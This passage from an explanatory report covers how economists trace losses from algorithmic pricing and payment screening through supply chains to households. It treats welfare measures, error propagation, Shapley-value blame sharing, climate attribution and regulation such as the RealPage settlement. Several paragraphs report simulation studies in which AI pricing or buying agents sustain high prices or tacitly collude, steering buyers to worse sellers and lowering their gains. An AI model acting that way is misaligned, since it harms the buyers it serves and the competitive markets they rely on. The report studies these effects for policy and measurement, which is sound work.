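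Combining the data with a model of the Japanese economy gives an estimate that the disaster lowered GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the model gives 0.21 points, so more than half of the estimated loss came through supply chains. Both figures depend on the model's estimates of how easily firms could replace inputs, while the falls in the table come from comparing firms directly.

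The studies disagree about how easily firms can replace one supplier's goods with another's. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results for American firms fit a model in which they hardly can, while Carvalho and colleagues found that Japanese firms could to some extent. The American study uses quarterly sales and relatively important supply links, whereas the Japanese one uses yearly sales and links of every size, so the difference may lie in how much time firms had and how much they depended on each supplier.

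Both studies measure lost sales after production stopped. They support using network models for refused payments and shipments, but they do not test whether a higher fuel price spreads as the Leontief model predicts. The 2025 tariffs come closer to such a test because they raised costs without cutting off the supply of goods.

### What industry averages hide

An input-output table treats an industry as one large firm. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023) measures how much predictive accuracy this simplification loses by running the same shocks through a network of firms and through the industry-level network made from it. The researchers started with the fall in firms' activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, then created 1,000 artificial shocks that hit different firms but reduced each industry's capacity by exactly the same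 amount.

The industry-level network gave the same loss of output every time, 9.6%, because it did not distinguish which firms had stopped. In the firm-level network, most industries' losses varied widely from one shock to the next. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* also reports that, for the actual pandemic shock, the industry-level network understated lost output by 59.5% for electronics makers and 53.5% for machinery makers. A 10% fall in an industry's capacity can mean that ten firms each produce a little less, or that the only maker of a particular part has closed, and customers' losses differ greatly between the two cases.

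Averages can hide just as much about prices. Suppose pricing software raises the price of diesel by 10% at truck stops that sell 20% of the fuel in the invented economy, and other sellers' prices stay the same. The average price of fuel rises by 2%, and the industry model gives a 0.6% rise in transport prices and a 0.22% rise in food prices. But if the trucks that carry food all fill up at the affected truck stops, their rates rise by 3%, and food rises by 0.7%, more than three times as much. Firms that ship furniture with other hauliers pay nothing extra. An analyst with only the industry table would find a small harm to everyone instead of a larger one concentrated on people who buy food.

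Firm-level records could correct this, but those in the two disaster studies have gaps. The Japanese files record who supplies whom but not how much, and each firm could list only 24 suppliers and 24 customers, so the researchers filled in missing links from other firms' lists. The American reports cover only listed companies and generally leave out customers below the 10% threshold. Neither source gives the price of each purchase or identifies the firms that use pricing software. To follow an overcharge from one truck stop to one supermarket, a researcher would need invoices with unit prices and quantities, matched to the dates each seller adopted the software.

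## From price changes to losses

An input-output model gives the percentage rise in each price, but a household's loss also depends on what it buys. Economists measure that loss by the compensating variation, which *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) defines as the transfer of money that restores a consumer's "baseline utility", meaning how well off the consumer was, by their own standards, before prices changed.

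### Adding up a household's loss

The simplest estimate assumes that the household needs enough money to go on buying exactly what it bought before:

loss = the sum, over all goods, of (quantity bought before × rise in price)

A household needs extra money to buy the same amount of a good as before, equal to its earlier spending on the good times the percentage rise in the good's price. In the invented economy, a 10% rise in fuel prices raised transport prices by 3% and food prices by 1.1%. Suppose one household spends $50,000 a year, 4% of it on fuel, 6% on transport and 15% on food. A poorer household spends $20,000 a year, 5% of it on fuel, 4% on transport and 30% on food.

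| | Price rise | Loss, $50,000 household | Loss, $20,000 household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 10% | $200.00 | $100.00 |
| Transport | 3% | $90.00 | $24.00 |
| Food | 1.1% | $82.50 | $66.00 |
| Total | | $372.50 | $190.00 |
| Share of budget | | 0.75% | 0.95% |

Counting only fuel would miss almost half of each household's loss. The poorer household loses fewer dollars but a larger share of its budget, mainly because so much of that budget goes to food.

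These losses are proportional to the price rise. If every fuel seller charged 3% more, as German stations did where two rivals had both adopted pricing software, the households would lose about $112 and $57 a year. If prices rose only as much as the average German adopter's, which was less than 0.5%, they would lose less than $19 and $10.

Researchers have combined household budgets with input-output tables for half a century. Stucker (1976), in *The Impact of Energy Price Increases on Households*, counted both what households at each income level spent on energy directly and the energy used to make the other goods they bought. *Burden of the global energy price crisis on households* did the same for 201 spending groups in 116 countries after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In its scenarios, higher energy prices raised households' total spending by 2.7% to 4.8%.

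The simple estimate is too high because people buy less of a good when its price rises and switch to something they like almost as much. For a single good, the error is roughly half the elasticity of demand times the percentage price rise. The error is too small to matter for a 1% overcharge, but with an elasticity of 1, a 10% rise makes the estimate about 5% too high. *The effects of energy price changes* (Renner, Lay and Schleicher, 2019) simulated larger rises using household surveys from Indonesia. The simple estimate was about 10% too high for a 20% rise in energy prices, and more than 20% too high for electricity and petrol when prices rose by 50%.

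### Transfers and deadweight loss

Households in the invented economy spend $20 billion on fuel, $30 billion on transport and $100 billion on food. The price rises cost them $2 billion on fuel, $0.9 billion on transport and $1.1 billion on food, or $4 billion in total. Fuel sellers charge 10% more on sales of $40 billion, which is also $4 billion. The totals match because hauliers and food firms pass on all their added costs.

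This $4 billion is a transfer from households to fuel sellers. It harms the households, but the economy as a whole hasn't lost it, and some of it returns to households that own shares in fuel companies.

Deadweight loss is value that nobody receives because trades no longer happen. Suppose the richer household buys 500 gallons of fuel at $4.00. The price rises by 40 cents and the household buys 25 gallons fewer. It pays $190 more for the 475 gallons it still buys. It also loses the benefit of the other 25, which were worth between $4.00 and $4.40 each to it. At an average of 20 cents above the old price, that comes to $5. The general formula, which Econlib's *Deadweight loss from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax* derives for a straight demand curve and a constant cost, is

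deadweight loss = ½ × elasticity × (price rise)² × quantity ÷ price

On a graph of demand, this loss is a triangle, called a Harberger triangle after Arnold Harberger. Hines (1999), in *Three Sides of Harberger Triangles*, recounts that economists very rarely estimated such losses before Harberger's papers. The loss grows with the square of the price rise, so a small rise causes almost no loss. If the price in the example rose by 1%, the household would transfer about $20 to the sellers and the deadweight loss would be five cents.

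The triangle approximates the deadweight loss well only if the old price equalled the cost of supply. Suppose fuel already sold for 80 cents a gallon more than it cost, because of taxes and the seller's margin. The seller and the government together then lose another 80 cents on each gallon the household stops buying. With the 10% rise, the deadweight loss is $25 instead of $5. With the 1% rise, it is $2.05 instead of five cents, or about a tenth of the transfer. *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (2017) gives the rule that, for a small change, the welfare loss is the gap between price and cost times the fall in the quantity sold. Any part of the tax that covers the damage from pollution isn't a loss, because burning less fuel also prevents that damage.

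The same rule applies at every stage of a supply chain. When a family buys less food because of the diesel overcharge, the supermarket, the haulier and the farmer also lose their margins on the food it no longer buys.

These losses can be large where firms have a lot of market power. Chow, Kasahara and Sugita (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function*, compared Chile's three largest manufacturing industries in 1996 with a hypothetical market in which firms charged only the cost of an extra unit. They estimated that market power caused a deadweight loss of about 3% to 6% of industry revenue, more than standard triangle calculations produce. These estimates cover all market power in those industries, so they suggest how large the deadweight loss from lasting high prices can be, but not how much of it software causes.

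*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents set prices. When the goods were identical, prices only divided a fixed total gain between buyers and sellers. When the goods differed, high prices also reduced the total. Changing the information that the agents received cut this loss to between 2% and 6%, and a fuller redesign cut it to 0.8%. The redesign also raised consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, from 33.7 to 66.1 per period, close to the 71.5 that competition would give.

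An estimate of harm should report the buyers' loss and the total loss separately. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) gives an example from a simulated market in which AI programs do the buying. Under one policy, buyers gained 20.14 more than under another and sellers earned 14.51 less, so the total rose by only 5.64 after rounding. Most of the buyers' gain came from sellers, which neither the total nor the buyers' figure would show on its own.

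### Losses that price data miss

When a good disappears from the shops, it has no new price, so the loss can't be estimated by multiplying the price change by the old quantity. Suppose a patient buys ten packs of a medicine a year at $20 each. The first pack is worth $100 to the patient, and the value of each further pack falls evenly to $20 for the tenth. If refused payments stop all imports, the patient loses packs worth $600 that would have cost $200, a net loss of $400 a year, even though no recorded price has changed. Nobody knows what the first pack was worth, because researchers only see purchases near the usual price. What people would pay also depends on their income, so measuring losses this way puts a low value on a poor patient's loss.

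Shortages do more damage when the goods that remain go to the wrong places. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) studies the American petrol shortage of 1973–74, when controls held the price down. In February 1974 the country was about 9% short of petrol. More than 90% of surveyed stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases, while Idaho and Montana reported no rationing. Albrecht and colleagues estimate that sending petrol to the wrong places cost between one and nine times as much as the Harberger triangle. Refused payments can have a similar effect, because an importer whose payments don't go through can't outbid other buyers, however badly its customers need the goods.

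Buyers can also lose by paying the same price for something worse. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which an AI agent chooses a seller for the buyer, and measures the buyer's gain as quality minus price. In the fair version, the best seller won most often and the average gain was 0.303. In another version it was 0.191, or 37% lower. An analyst with only price data would miss any part of this loss that came from lower quality.

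A household's shopping bill also leaves out job losses, such as those Borchert and colleagues found at exporters whose local banks had lost foreign correspondent banks. A worker who earns $700 a week and spends 20 weeks out of work loses $14,000, as much as the diesel overcharge costs 37 households like the richer one. Unemployment benefits shift part of this loss to taxpayers but don't remove it. Adding lost wages to the employer's lost sales would count the wages twice, since the sales would have paid them.

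A money measure can also miss hardship. In Renner and colleagues' simulation, a 20% rise in electricity prices pushed another 0.23% of Indonesians below the national poverty line, but another 2.8% to 4.3% below the researchers' two thresholds for adequate use of modern energy. Their data also suggest that households burn more firewood when modern fuels become more expensive. The compensating variation may leave out the harm that the smoke does to the households' health.

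### Gains to set against the losses

Automation can lower a seller's costs, and buyers gain if the seller passes on some of the saving. In Tadigotla's simulation, the learning programs cut prices on average whenever costs fell, but generally by less than the cost saving. Buyers would therefore gain if the saving came from automation, but in every version of the simulation, their average surplus after costs fell was lower than it would have been with competing sellers.

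Some gains and losses come at different times. In Calder-Wang and Kim's study, tenants whose landlords used pricing software paid less than other tenants in the recession but more in the recovery. A family that moved in after the recession would have paid the higher rents without the earlier saving.

Software that sets different prices for different customers helps some of them while hurting others. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows what one can learn about the net effect on customers from prices and quantities alone. Suppose a seller with no costs and no competitors charges everyone $10 and sells 100 units, one to each buyer. It then uses customer data to sell 75 units to one group at $8 and 45 units to another at $12.

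At most 50 people in the $12 group could have been buying at $10. If there had been more, charging everyone $8 would have sold over 125 units and earned more than the original $1,000, so the seller would have charged $8 from the start. At least 50 of the original buyers therefore save $2 each, or $100 in total. People in the $12 group lose at most $2 each and, by Thereze and Vaidya's formula, at most about $97 in total. Buyers as a group therefore gain at least $3, although 45 of them now pay $2 more.

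If the $8 group had bought 70 units instead of 75, the method would not show whether buyers as a group had gained or lost. It also assumes that demand stayed the same and that the seller chose the most profitable prices both times. Thereze and Vaidya suggest that regulators use it to decide which cases need a fuller study.

Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, study when more customer data always helps or always harms buyers, including when sellers can only partly tell their customers apart. In their example, perfect data would lower the price for one type of customer, but imperfect data raises it for a third of them. They confirm the economist Arthur Pigou's classic result that price discrimination harms buyers as a group when demand curves are straight lines. With some other demand curves, more data always helps, and in many cases the effect depends on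 what the seller learns.

### Who bears the loss

Poorer households don't always lose a larger share of their budgets, as the one in the example did. In Renner and colleagues' Indonesian simulation, a 20% rise in the price of petrol cost the poorest households about 0.4% of their spending and the richest about 0.7%, because many poor households have no motorcycle. The minority of poor households that bought petrol spent 5.2% of their budgets on it, compared with an average of 1.9% across all poor households, so they would lose nearly three times the average.

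In *Inflation*, Chakrabarti, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate inflation for different groups of US households by multiplying each group's spending shares by local price rises. In April 2026, after fuel prices jumped, rural households' inflation was 0.79 percentage points above the national average. Low- and middle-income households also faced above-average inflation, partly because they spend a larger share of their budgets on petrol than high-income households do.

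Over longer periods the differences are less clear. The Cleveland Fed's *Did Inflation Affect Households Differently* (2025) found that the poorest fifth faced inflation 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points above the headline rate from late 2022 into 2024. But Chien's *U.S. Inflation Inequality between 2010 and 2023* (2026) found that the gaps between households were stable or smaller than in earlier decades, although different goods drove each group's inflation. Gindelsky and Martin's *Rethinking inflation heterogeneity* found much smaller gaps using price indices from the national accounts, which reflect the rising cost of financial services that richer households use. These studies combine all prices, so a rise that hits one group can offset a rise that hits another. An overcharge on diesel affects fewer goods, so its effects on different groups are less likely to offset each other.

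Spending figures can also make the wrong group look worse off. Liberty Street Economics' *Same Shock, Different Roads* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog, tracked 200,000 Americans' spending at petrol stations when prices jumped in March 2026. Households earning less than $40,000 spent 12% more and bought 7% less petrol, while those earning over $125,000 spent 19% more and bought 1% less. The national average, a 3% fall in consumption, matches neither group. Both sets of figures imply a price rise of about 20%, so each group lost nearly 20 cents for every dollar it used to spend on petrol. Poorer households took more of that loss by giving up journeys or making them another way, so extra spending alone would suggest that richer households lost more.

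Households may also cut back on other goods. *Energy price shocks in Europe and its impacts on vulnerable households* found that low-income Europeans were less able than others to reduce their energy use, and partly offset the higher cost by buying less food.

Even the average loss for one income group can be misleading. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, used households' cola purchase records to estimate the compensating variation for a tax on sugary drinks. They used the purchases to infer up to ten types of household within each of three income groups. Ignoring differences within income groups understated the losses by up to about 90%.

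## Joining the links: accumulated error and shared causes

An analyst estimates a household's loss by multiplying the results of the earlier steps, so the error in each step carries into the answer. Suppose a study finds that pricing software raised the price of diesel by 10 cents a gallon, with a standard error of 4 cents, or 40%. Hauliers and shops pass on 80% of the increase, give or take 10 percentage points, an error of 12.5%. Growing and delivering one household's food takes 50 gallons a year, give or take 10, an error of 20%. The household therefore loses $0.10 × 0.8 × 50, or $4.00 a year.

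### Combining the errors

JCGM (2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, publishes the international guide to measurement uncertainty. Its rule for a product of independent estimates is to add the squares of the relative errors and take the square root:

combined error = √(0.40² + 0.125² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.46

The loss is therefore $4.00, with a standard error of about $1.86. The combined error of 46% is smaller than the sum of the three errors, 72.5%, because independent errors partly cancel.

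Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight. Perfect knowledge of pass-through would lower the combined error only from 46% to 45%, while halving the error in the software's effect would lower it to 31%. A more detailed input-output table is therefore of little use when the estimate of the first price change is poor. If the plausible range for that change includes zero, so does the range for the household's loss, however well the analyst knows everything else.

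An error of 12.5% for pass-through may also be too low. Amiti and colleagues estimate that a 10% tariff raises consumer prices by 2.6%. Dividing half the width of that estimate's 95% range by 1.96, the JCGM method, gives a standard error of about 29% of the estimate.

When an analyst knows only the limits of a value, JCGM treats everything between them as equally likely and divides half the width by √3 to get the standard error. The wholesaler without competitors in the earlier example passed on 50% or 133% of a cost rise, depending on the shape of demand. Those limits give a midpoint of about 92% and a standard error of 24 points, or 26% of the midpoint. Using 26% instead of 12.5% raises the combined error from 46% to 52%.

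### Errors that move together

JCGM uses ten electrical resistors to show the danger of assuming that errors are independent. Each resistor is calibrated against the same 1,000-ohm standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, the resistors have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts them all in the same direction. The rule for independent errors would give 0.32 ohm. An analyst who adds up losses in ten industries, all calculated from one estimate of the diesel overcharge, faces the same problem.

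Errors in different links can also have a common cause. If more truck stops follow the software's prices than the analyst believes, the analyst will underestimate the overcharge. The analyst will also underestimate the pass-through, because more hauliers face the higher cost. If these two errors always moved together, they would add up to 52.5%, and the combined error for the whole chain would be 56%.

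JCGM's remedy is to treat the common influence as a separate input. Here the analyst would estimate the share of truck stops that follow the software's users, then calculate both the overcharge and the pass-through from that share.

Shared errors can also cancel out. If an analyst calculates pass-through by dividing the rise in freight rates by the estimated rise in diesel prices, overestimating the diesel rise makes pass-through too low. Multiplying the two gives back the rise in freight rates, so the result doesn't show how much of that rise the software caused.

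### Simulating the whole chain

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) describes the Monte Carlo method as an alternative to the formula. A computer draws a random value for each link from its plausible range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the range to report.

For the diesel example, the formula gives a 95% range of $0.36 to $7.64. If each link's errors follow a bell curve, a simulation gives about $0.80 to $8.20. The simulated range extends further above $4.00 than below it because high values compound when multiplied. In each run, a simulation can also draw a single value for the share of truck stops that follow the software's users and use it in both links, so that the links' errors move together.

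Calder-Wang and Kim's two estimates of RealPage's overcharge, $25 and $53 a month, rest on different theories of which landlords act together. A simulation that randomly drew each theory half the time would centre on $39, which neither theory predicts, and would not show which theory is right. It is clearer to report a separate range for each theory and to state how much of each range comes from each link.

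### Two systems and one price rise

Courts often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The test works poorly when causes overlap. Suppose either of two pricing systems alone would raise the price of a delivery by $6, and both together raise it by $8. Removing either one would lower the price by only $2, so the test attributes $2 to each system and leaves the other $4 unattributed.

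*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a standard legal example in which two people carelessly light separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have been enough, so neither person counts as a cause under the "but for" test. Ferey and Dehez argue that a cause can be unnecessary and still have contributed to the harm.

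The estimated contributions of separate causes can also add up to more than the total harm. In German postcodes with two petrol stations, margins rose only where both had adopted pricing software. Removing the software from either station would have removed the whole increase, so a test that removes one cause at a time would assign 100% of it to each. The estimated contributions to the Flash Crash can likewise add up to more than the fall.

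The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides the total exactly. The analyst imagines including the systems one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the amount each adds. Whichever of the two delivery systems comes first adds $6 and the other adds $2, so each averages $4.

The shares need not be equal. Ferey and Dehez describe three firms that pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where 75 units are lethal. One firm pours 50 units and the others 30 each. Under the "but for" test, only the largest polluter is a cause, because the other two firms' 60 units would not have killed the fish. American law also has the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of acts sufficient for the harm. All three firms meet that test, but it provides no way to divide the loss. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the loss to the largest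 polluter and one sixth to each of the others.

All of these methods still depend on the choice of counterfactual. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives an example of two polluting firms that may each emit 10 units with due care. Firm A emits 15 and firm B 25, and the harm in money is the square of the total, or 1,600. If A had emitted its permitted 10, the harm would have been 1,225, so its carelessness caused 375. If A had not operated at all, the harm would have been 625, so its activity caused 975. When a manager would have raised a price even without the software, an analyst must likewise choose whether the counterfactual removes only the software or the whole decision to raise the price.

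### Causation or a rule for sharing blame

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a loss among its causes that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the total, causes with identical effects must get equal shares, a cause that never makes a difference must get none, and dividing two losses separately and adding each cause's shares must give the same result as dividing the combined loss. In *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2021) apply the Shapley value to firms that fix prices together. Under European Union law, a victim can claim the full loss from any one of them, and the firms must then share the bill according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused".

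Napel and Welter show that market shares are usually a poor guide to each firm's responsibility for the harm a cartel causes. In a cartel of two firms, each owes half the damages, even if one is much larger, because competition would have returned if either had left. In a larger cartel, a firm that would have competed hard for a customer owes more of that customer's loss than a more distant firm does.

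The calculation needs a price for every possible group of participating systems. Two systems form three groups, but ten form 1,023, and analysts can usually observe the price for just one or a few. Napel and Welter suggest estimating the other prices by simulating the market or by studying periods when membership changed. An analyst of pricing software could also use periods when different groups of sellers had adopted it.

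Installing one system alone would raise the price by $6, and removing one of two would lower it by $2. Both effects are observable in principle, but neither change moves the price by $4, the Shapley value. If one system arrived a year before the other, it raised the price by $6 at the time, and averaging over both orders discards that history. The Shapley value is therefore best understood as a rule for sharing a loss, built from causal estimates. A regulator who wants to know what banning one system would achieve needs the $2 figure, because the $4 figure would overstate the effect.

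Other work on blame supports this reading. *Responsibility and blame* considers two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. It assigns each thrower a degree of responsibility of one half, but leaves open whether each should pay $50. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) also divides a group's blame with the Shapley value, but cites the philosopher David Cooper's view that collective responsibility cannot always be divided among individuals. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez match a weighted Shapley value to an American legal procedure that divides a loss by causation and then by responsibility, so the weights can reflect fault as well as effect.

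Liability shares based on the Shapley value can even fall on firms that caused none of the loss. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) models a supply network in which a firm that suffers a shock must cancel one of its contracts, the firm on the other side must cancel one of its own, and so on to the final customer. To encourage each firm to choose the cancellation that minimizes the network's total loss, the paper's rule makes every firm pay a fixed share of that loss, including firms off the affected route. The proposed shares equal a Shapley value based on how many supply routes pass through each firm. They are meant to create good incentives and do not measure who caused a particular loss.

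### What climate attribution has achieved

Climate researchers have gone furthest in tracing a named firm's conduct through several uncertain steps to a financial loss. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) starts with a public database of fossil fuel producers' emissions, including those from burning the fuel they sold. Callahan and Mankin ran a simplified climate model with all human emissions, then again without one firm's. The difference in warming between the two runs is that firm's contribution, which for Chevron was about 0.025°C in 2020.

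They next used 80 simulations from larger climate models to estimate how much global warming adds to the heat on each region's five hottest days of the year. Finally, they applied a statistical relationship between that heat and economic growth, estimated from 1979–2016 data for regions around the world. In the tropics, each extra degree on those days cuts growth by more than one percentage point, though economies recover within about three years.

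Callahan and Mankin repeated the calculation 10,000 times, drawing from the plausible values at every step. They estimate that extreme heat caused by 111 producers' emissions cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share is $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. That range implies a relative error of about 43%, close to the 46% in the diesel example.

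Shared causes are much less troublesome here, because losses rise almost in proportion to emissions. State-owned and investor-owned producers each account for about $14 trillion of losses, and the two shares add up to the total. The starting date matters more. A firm responsible for 5% of emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion of losses, but only $2.5 trillion if the count starts in 1990.

Critics have concentrated on the link from heat to income. Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, reran prominent studies and found the results fragile. They argue that the relationship varies too much between places and periods for such data to identify it reliably, although they do not deny that emissions do harm. Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026) found that widely used predictors, such as average temperature, are of little help in predicting GDP in data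 not used to fit the model. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) objects to explaining a rate of growth by a level of temperature, which implies that a country's climate determines how fast it grows. Callahan and Mankin allow for recovery after a heatwave, which answers part of that objection.

The retraction of a related study shows how much one weak input can matter. In December 2025, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) withdrew *The economic commitment of climate change* from *Nature* after two critiques. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that they would submit a revised version. According to Kun.uz's *Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors found* (2025), faulty figures for Uzbekistan in 1995–1999 had skewed the global result. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate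 economics isn’t broken* describes another fault, a larger version of the resistor problem. The study treated regions of the same country as independent, so its ranges were too narrow. Callahan and Mankin had left Uzbekistan out when they reconstructed regional incomes, but that step is separate from their estimate of how heat affects growth.

| Step | Climate attribution | Tracing a price rise |
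|---|---|---|
| Record of the cause | Public database of firms' emissions | Private records of the software's decisions |
| From the cause to the first change | Physical model of the climate | No settled model of how competitors respond |
| From the first change to each place or industry | Patterns from climate simulations | Pass-through rates and input-output tables |
| From the local change to money | Statistical link between heat and growth | Price rises multiplied by household spending |

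The most serious gap is the lack of a settled model for the first change. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whichever firm emits it, and Callahan and Mankin could check their climate model against an accepted estimate of human-caused warming (1.05°C against 1.07°C). But how strongly competitors react to a price depends on who else uses the software and what they expect. Callahan and Mankin's counterfactual leaves out market responses, such as other producers selling more oil if Chevron had sold none. An analysis of pricing software has to include these responses because they may be most of the effect.

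Putting a monetary value on the harm is more reliable for prices than for climate, because researchers can estimate fairly directly from a household's spending what a price rise costs it. They can also experiment on software, but not on the Earth's past emissions.

### Data that would tighten the chain

Data on the first price change are the most useful because its error is usually the largest. A decision log records each price the software recommended, the information it used, the software version and whether a manager accepted the price. Sellers and software vendors hold these logs for pricing, banks for screening, and trading firms for their own programs. Exchanges hold only the resulting orders.

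Anyone who has the logs and the old version of the program can replay past decisions with one thing changed. A vendor could remove competitors' prices and see what the program would have recommended, but not how competitors would have reacted to the different price or what a learning program would have learned from their reactions. Replay works better for screening payments, because one payment's score doesn't depend on how other banks behave. A bank could raise its alert threshold from 80 to 85, rerun last year's payments and list every alert that would have disappeared. It would still need timed checks by clerks to learn what screening by hand would have done.

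Vendors also know when each customer received each new version, so researchers can use these dates in a difference-in-differences comparison. The dates are most useful when the vendor sets the schedule for its own technical reasons, because sellers then do not choose when to switch versions.

The strongest evidence would come from a vendor or large seller turning the software off in randomly chosen towns and comparing prices there with prices in the other towns. Choosing whole towns rather than single stations would include the umbrella effect. Using four times as many towns would roughly halve the error in the estimate. The test might have to run for a year or more, because the German margins took about that long to rise. It would measure the software's effect now, which may differ from its effect in the years covered by a claim for losses.

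Further along the chain, buyers and sellers each hold the invoices an analyst needs for only their own transactions. Some tax authorities have broader records. Belgium's, for example, collects each firm's yearly sales to each business customer for value-added tax, but these totals do not separate prices from quantities. Retailers' checkout records show what shoppers paid.

No single organisation has data on the whole chain, and a vendor or seller whose software raised prices has little reason to volunteer its share. Napel and Welter suggest that former cartel members could pool sensitive data through a trusted intermediary, since some of them would expect to pay less if damages were divided accurately. The same might work for sellers who used the same software, if they had to share the cost of compensation.

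## What attribution can support in law and regulation

An estimate as uncertain as the diesel example's, a loss of $4.00 a year with a standard error of $1.86, can be good enough for a regulator to question a company but too weak for a court to order payment. Questioning the wrong company wastes some time and paperwork, whereas a court that relies on a wrong estimate makes a firm pay money it does not owe. Officials and judges therefore need more proof as the consequences for the firm grow.

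| Use | What officials or claimants need to show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and choosing cases | Software might be raising prices or stopping lawful trade | Time and paperwork |
| Impact assessment before deployment | What the system could do, and how sure the forecast is | A delay, or a risk nobody noticed |
| Conditions on use | The practice is likely to cost more than the condition | A useful feature lost, or a harmful one kept |
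| Fines | The firm broke a rule | An undeserved punishment |
| Damages | The breach injured this claimant, and roughly by how much | Money paid to or by the wrong people |

Suppose a regulator sees a 30% chance that pooling rivals' data costs buyers $100 million a year, and a 70% chance that it costs them nothing. A rule against pooling would cost sellers $10 million a year. On average, the rule would save buyers $20 million a year more than it costs sellers. A court would dismiss a claim for damages based on the same evidence, because the pooling probably did not injure anyone.

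### Monitoring and choosing cases

On 28 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (FTC, 2026). The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. They have 45 days from receiving the order to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. The orders are part of a market study, which the commission can carry out without suspecting anyone of breaking the law (James, 2026).

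The commission therefore needed no estimate of harm, but it did need the companies' own records. Wenk (2026) reports in *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* that the commission now says it questioned only consultancies in its 2024 study and "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions. Delta says it has never used personal data to target customers with individual fares, and Walmart and Target deny raising prices for particular shoppers. The orders concern people who buy from these companies or drive for them, so the new study will deal with first-order harm.

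Since 2018, the European Union's financial market rules, MiFID II, have required investment firms to report to regulators which person or algorithm decided on each trade and which one carried it out. A firm must give each algorithm its own identifier and use it consistently. Regulators can also ask the firm to describe the algorithm's strategy. A European investigator could therefore separate the orders of learning programs from those of programs that follow fixed rules.

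The United States built its Consolidated Audit Trail after the Flash Crash. It tracks orders for shares and options from placement until they trade or lapse, and links them to accounts, but it does not require an identifier for each algorithm or cover futures, where the crash began. The CFTC, which oversees futures, proposed in 2015 that algorithmic traders keep their source code available for inspection, but withdrew the proposal in 2020. CME's own rules require each order to be marked as sent by a person or an automated system.

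### Impact assessment before deployment

An impact assessment is a forecast, so it avoids the hardest part of attribution. European trading firms must test their algorithms before using them. Their yearly stress tests include running the systems at twice the peak message and trade volumes of the previous six months. These tests reduce the risk of a disorderly market but do not estimate what a disturbance would cost a flour mill or its customers.

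The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and to identify who is likely to be affected. For pricing, this covers life and health insurance but not fuel, rent or groceries. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027.

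A useful assessment of pricing software could be short. In the German fuel study, margins in small markets rose only where every station had adopted the software. A vendor could therefore report its share of each local market before signing up another client, and a regulator could look closely at markets where the last seller without the software is about to adopt it. This would be a rough forecast of where margins will rise, but a mistake would do little more than delay a contract.

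### Conditions on use

The best-documented conditions on pricing software come from the American government's case against RealPage, the supplier of rent-setting programs. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement it proposed on 24 November 2025:

- When recommending a rent, the software may use the landlord's own data and public data, but generally not competitors' private data.
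- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Existing models may not distinguish between places smaller than a state, and future ones may not distinguish between places within the country at all.
- If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move, the limits must be the same for rises and falls, and each landlord must set them.
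- A monitor checks RealPage's compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. RealPage must let the department inspect its code and explain, on request, how the software is trained and how it determines prices. This information would help a researcher estimate the software's effect, but the department obtains it to check compliance.

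The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. The non-profit American Antitrust Institute (2026) sent the department critical comments during the public consultation. The department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) answered eight comments and stood by the terms. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the terms in May 2026.

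The department based its case on the practice itself, not on a measured overcharge. It argued that sharing competitors' private data harms competition or is likely to, and that the software aligned landlords' prices. Its explanation of the terms describes features that tended to push rents up, such as a firm lower limit on recommended rents and a loose upper one, but gives no figure for what tenants lost.

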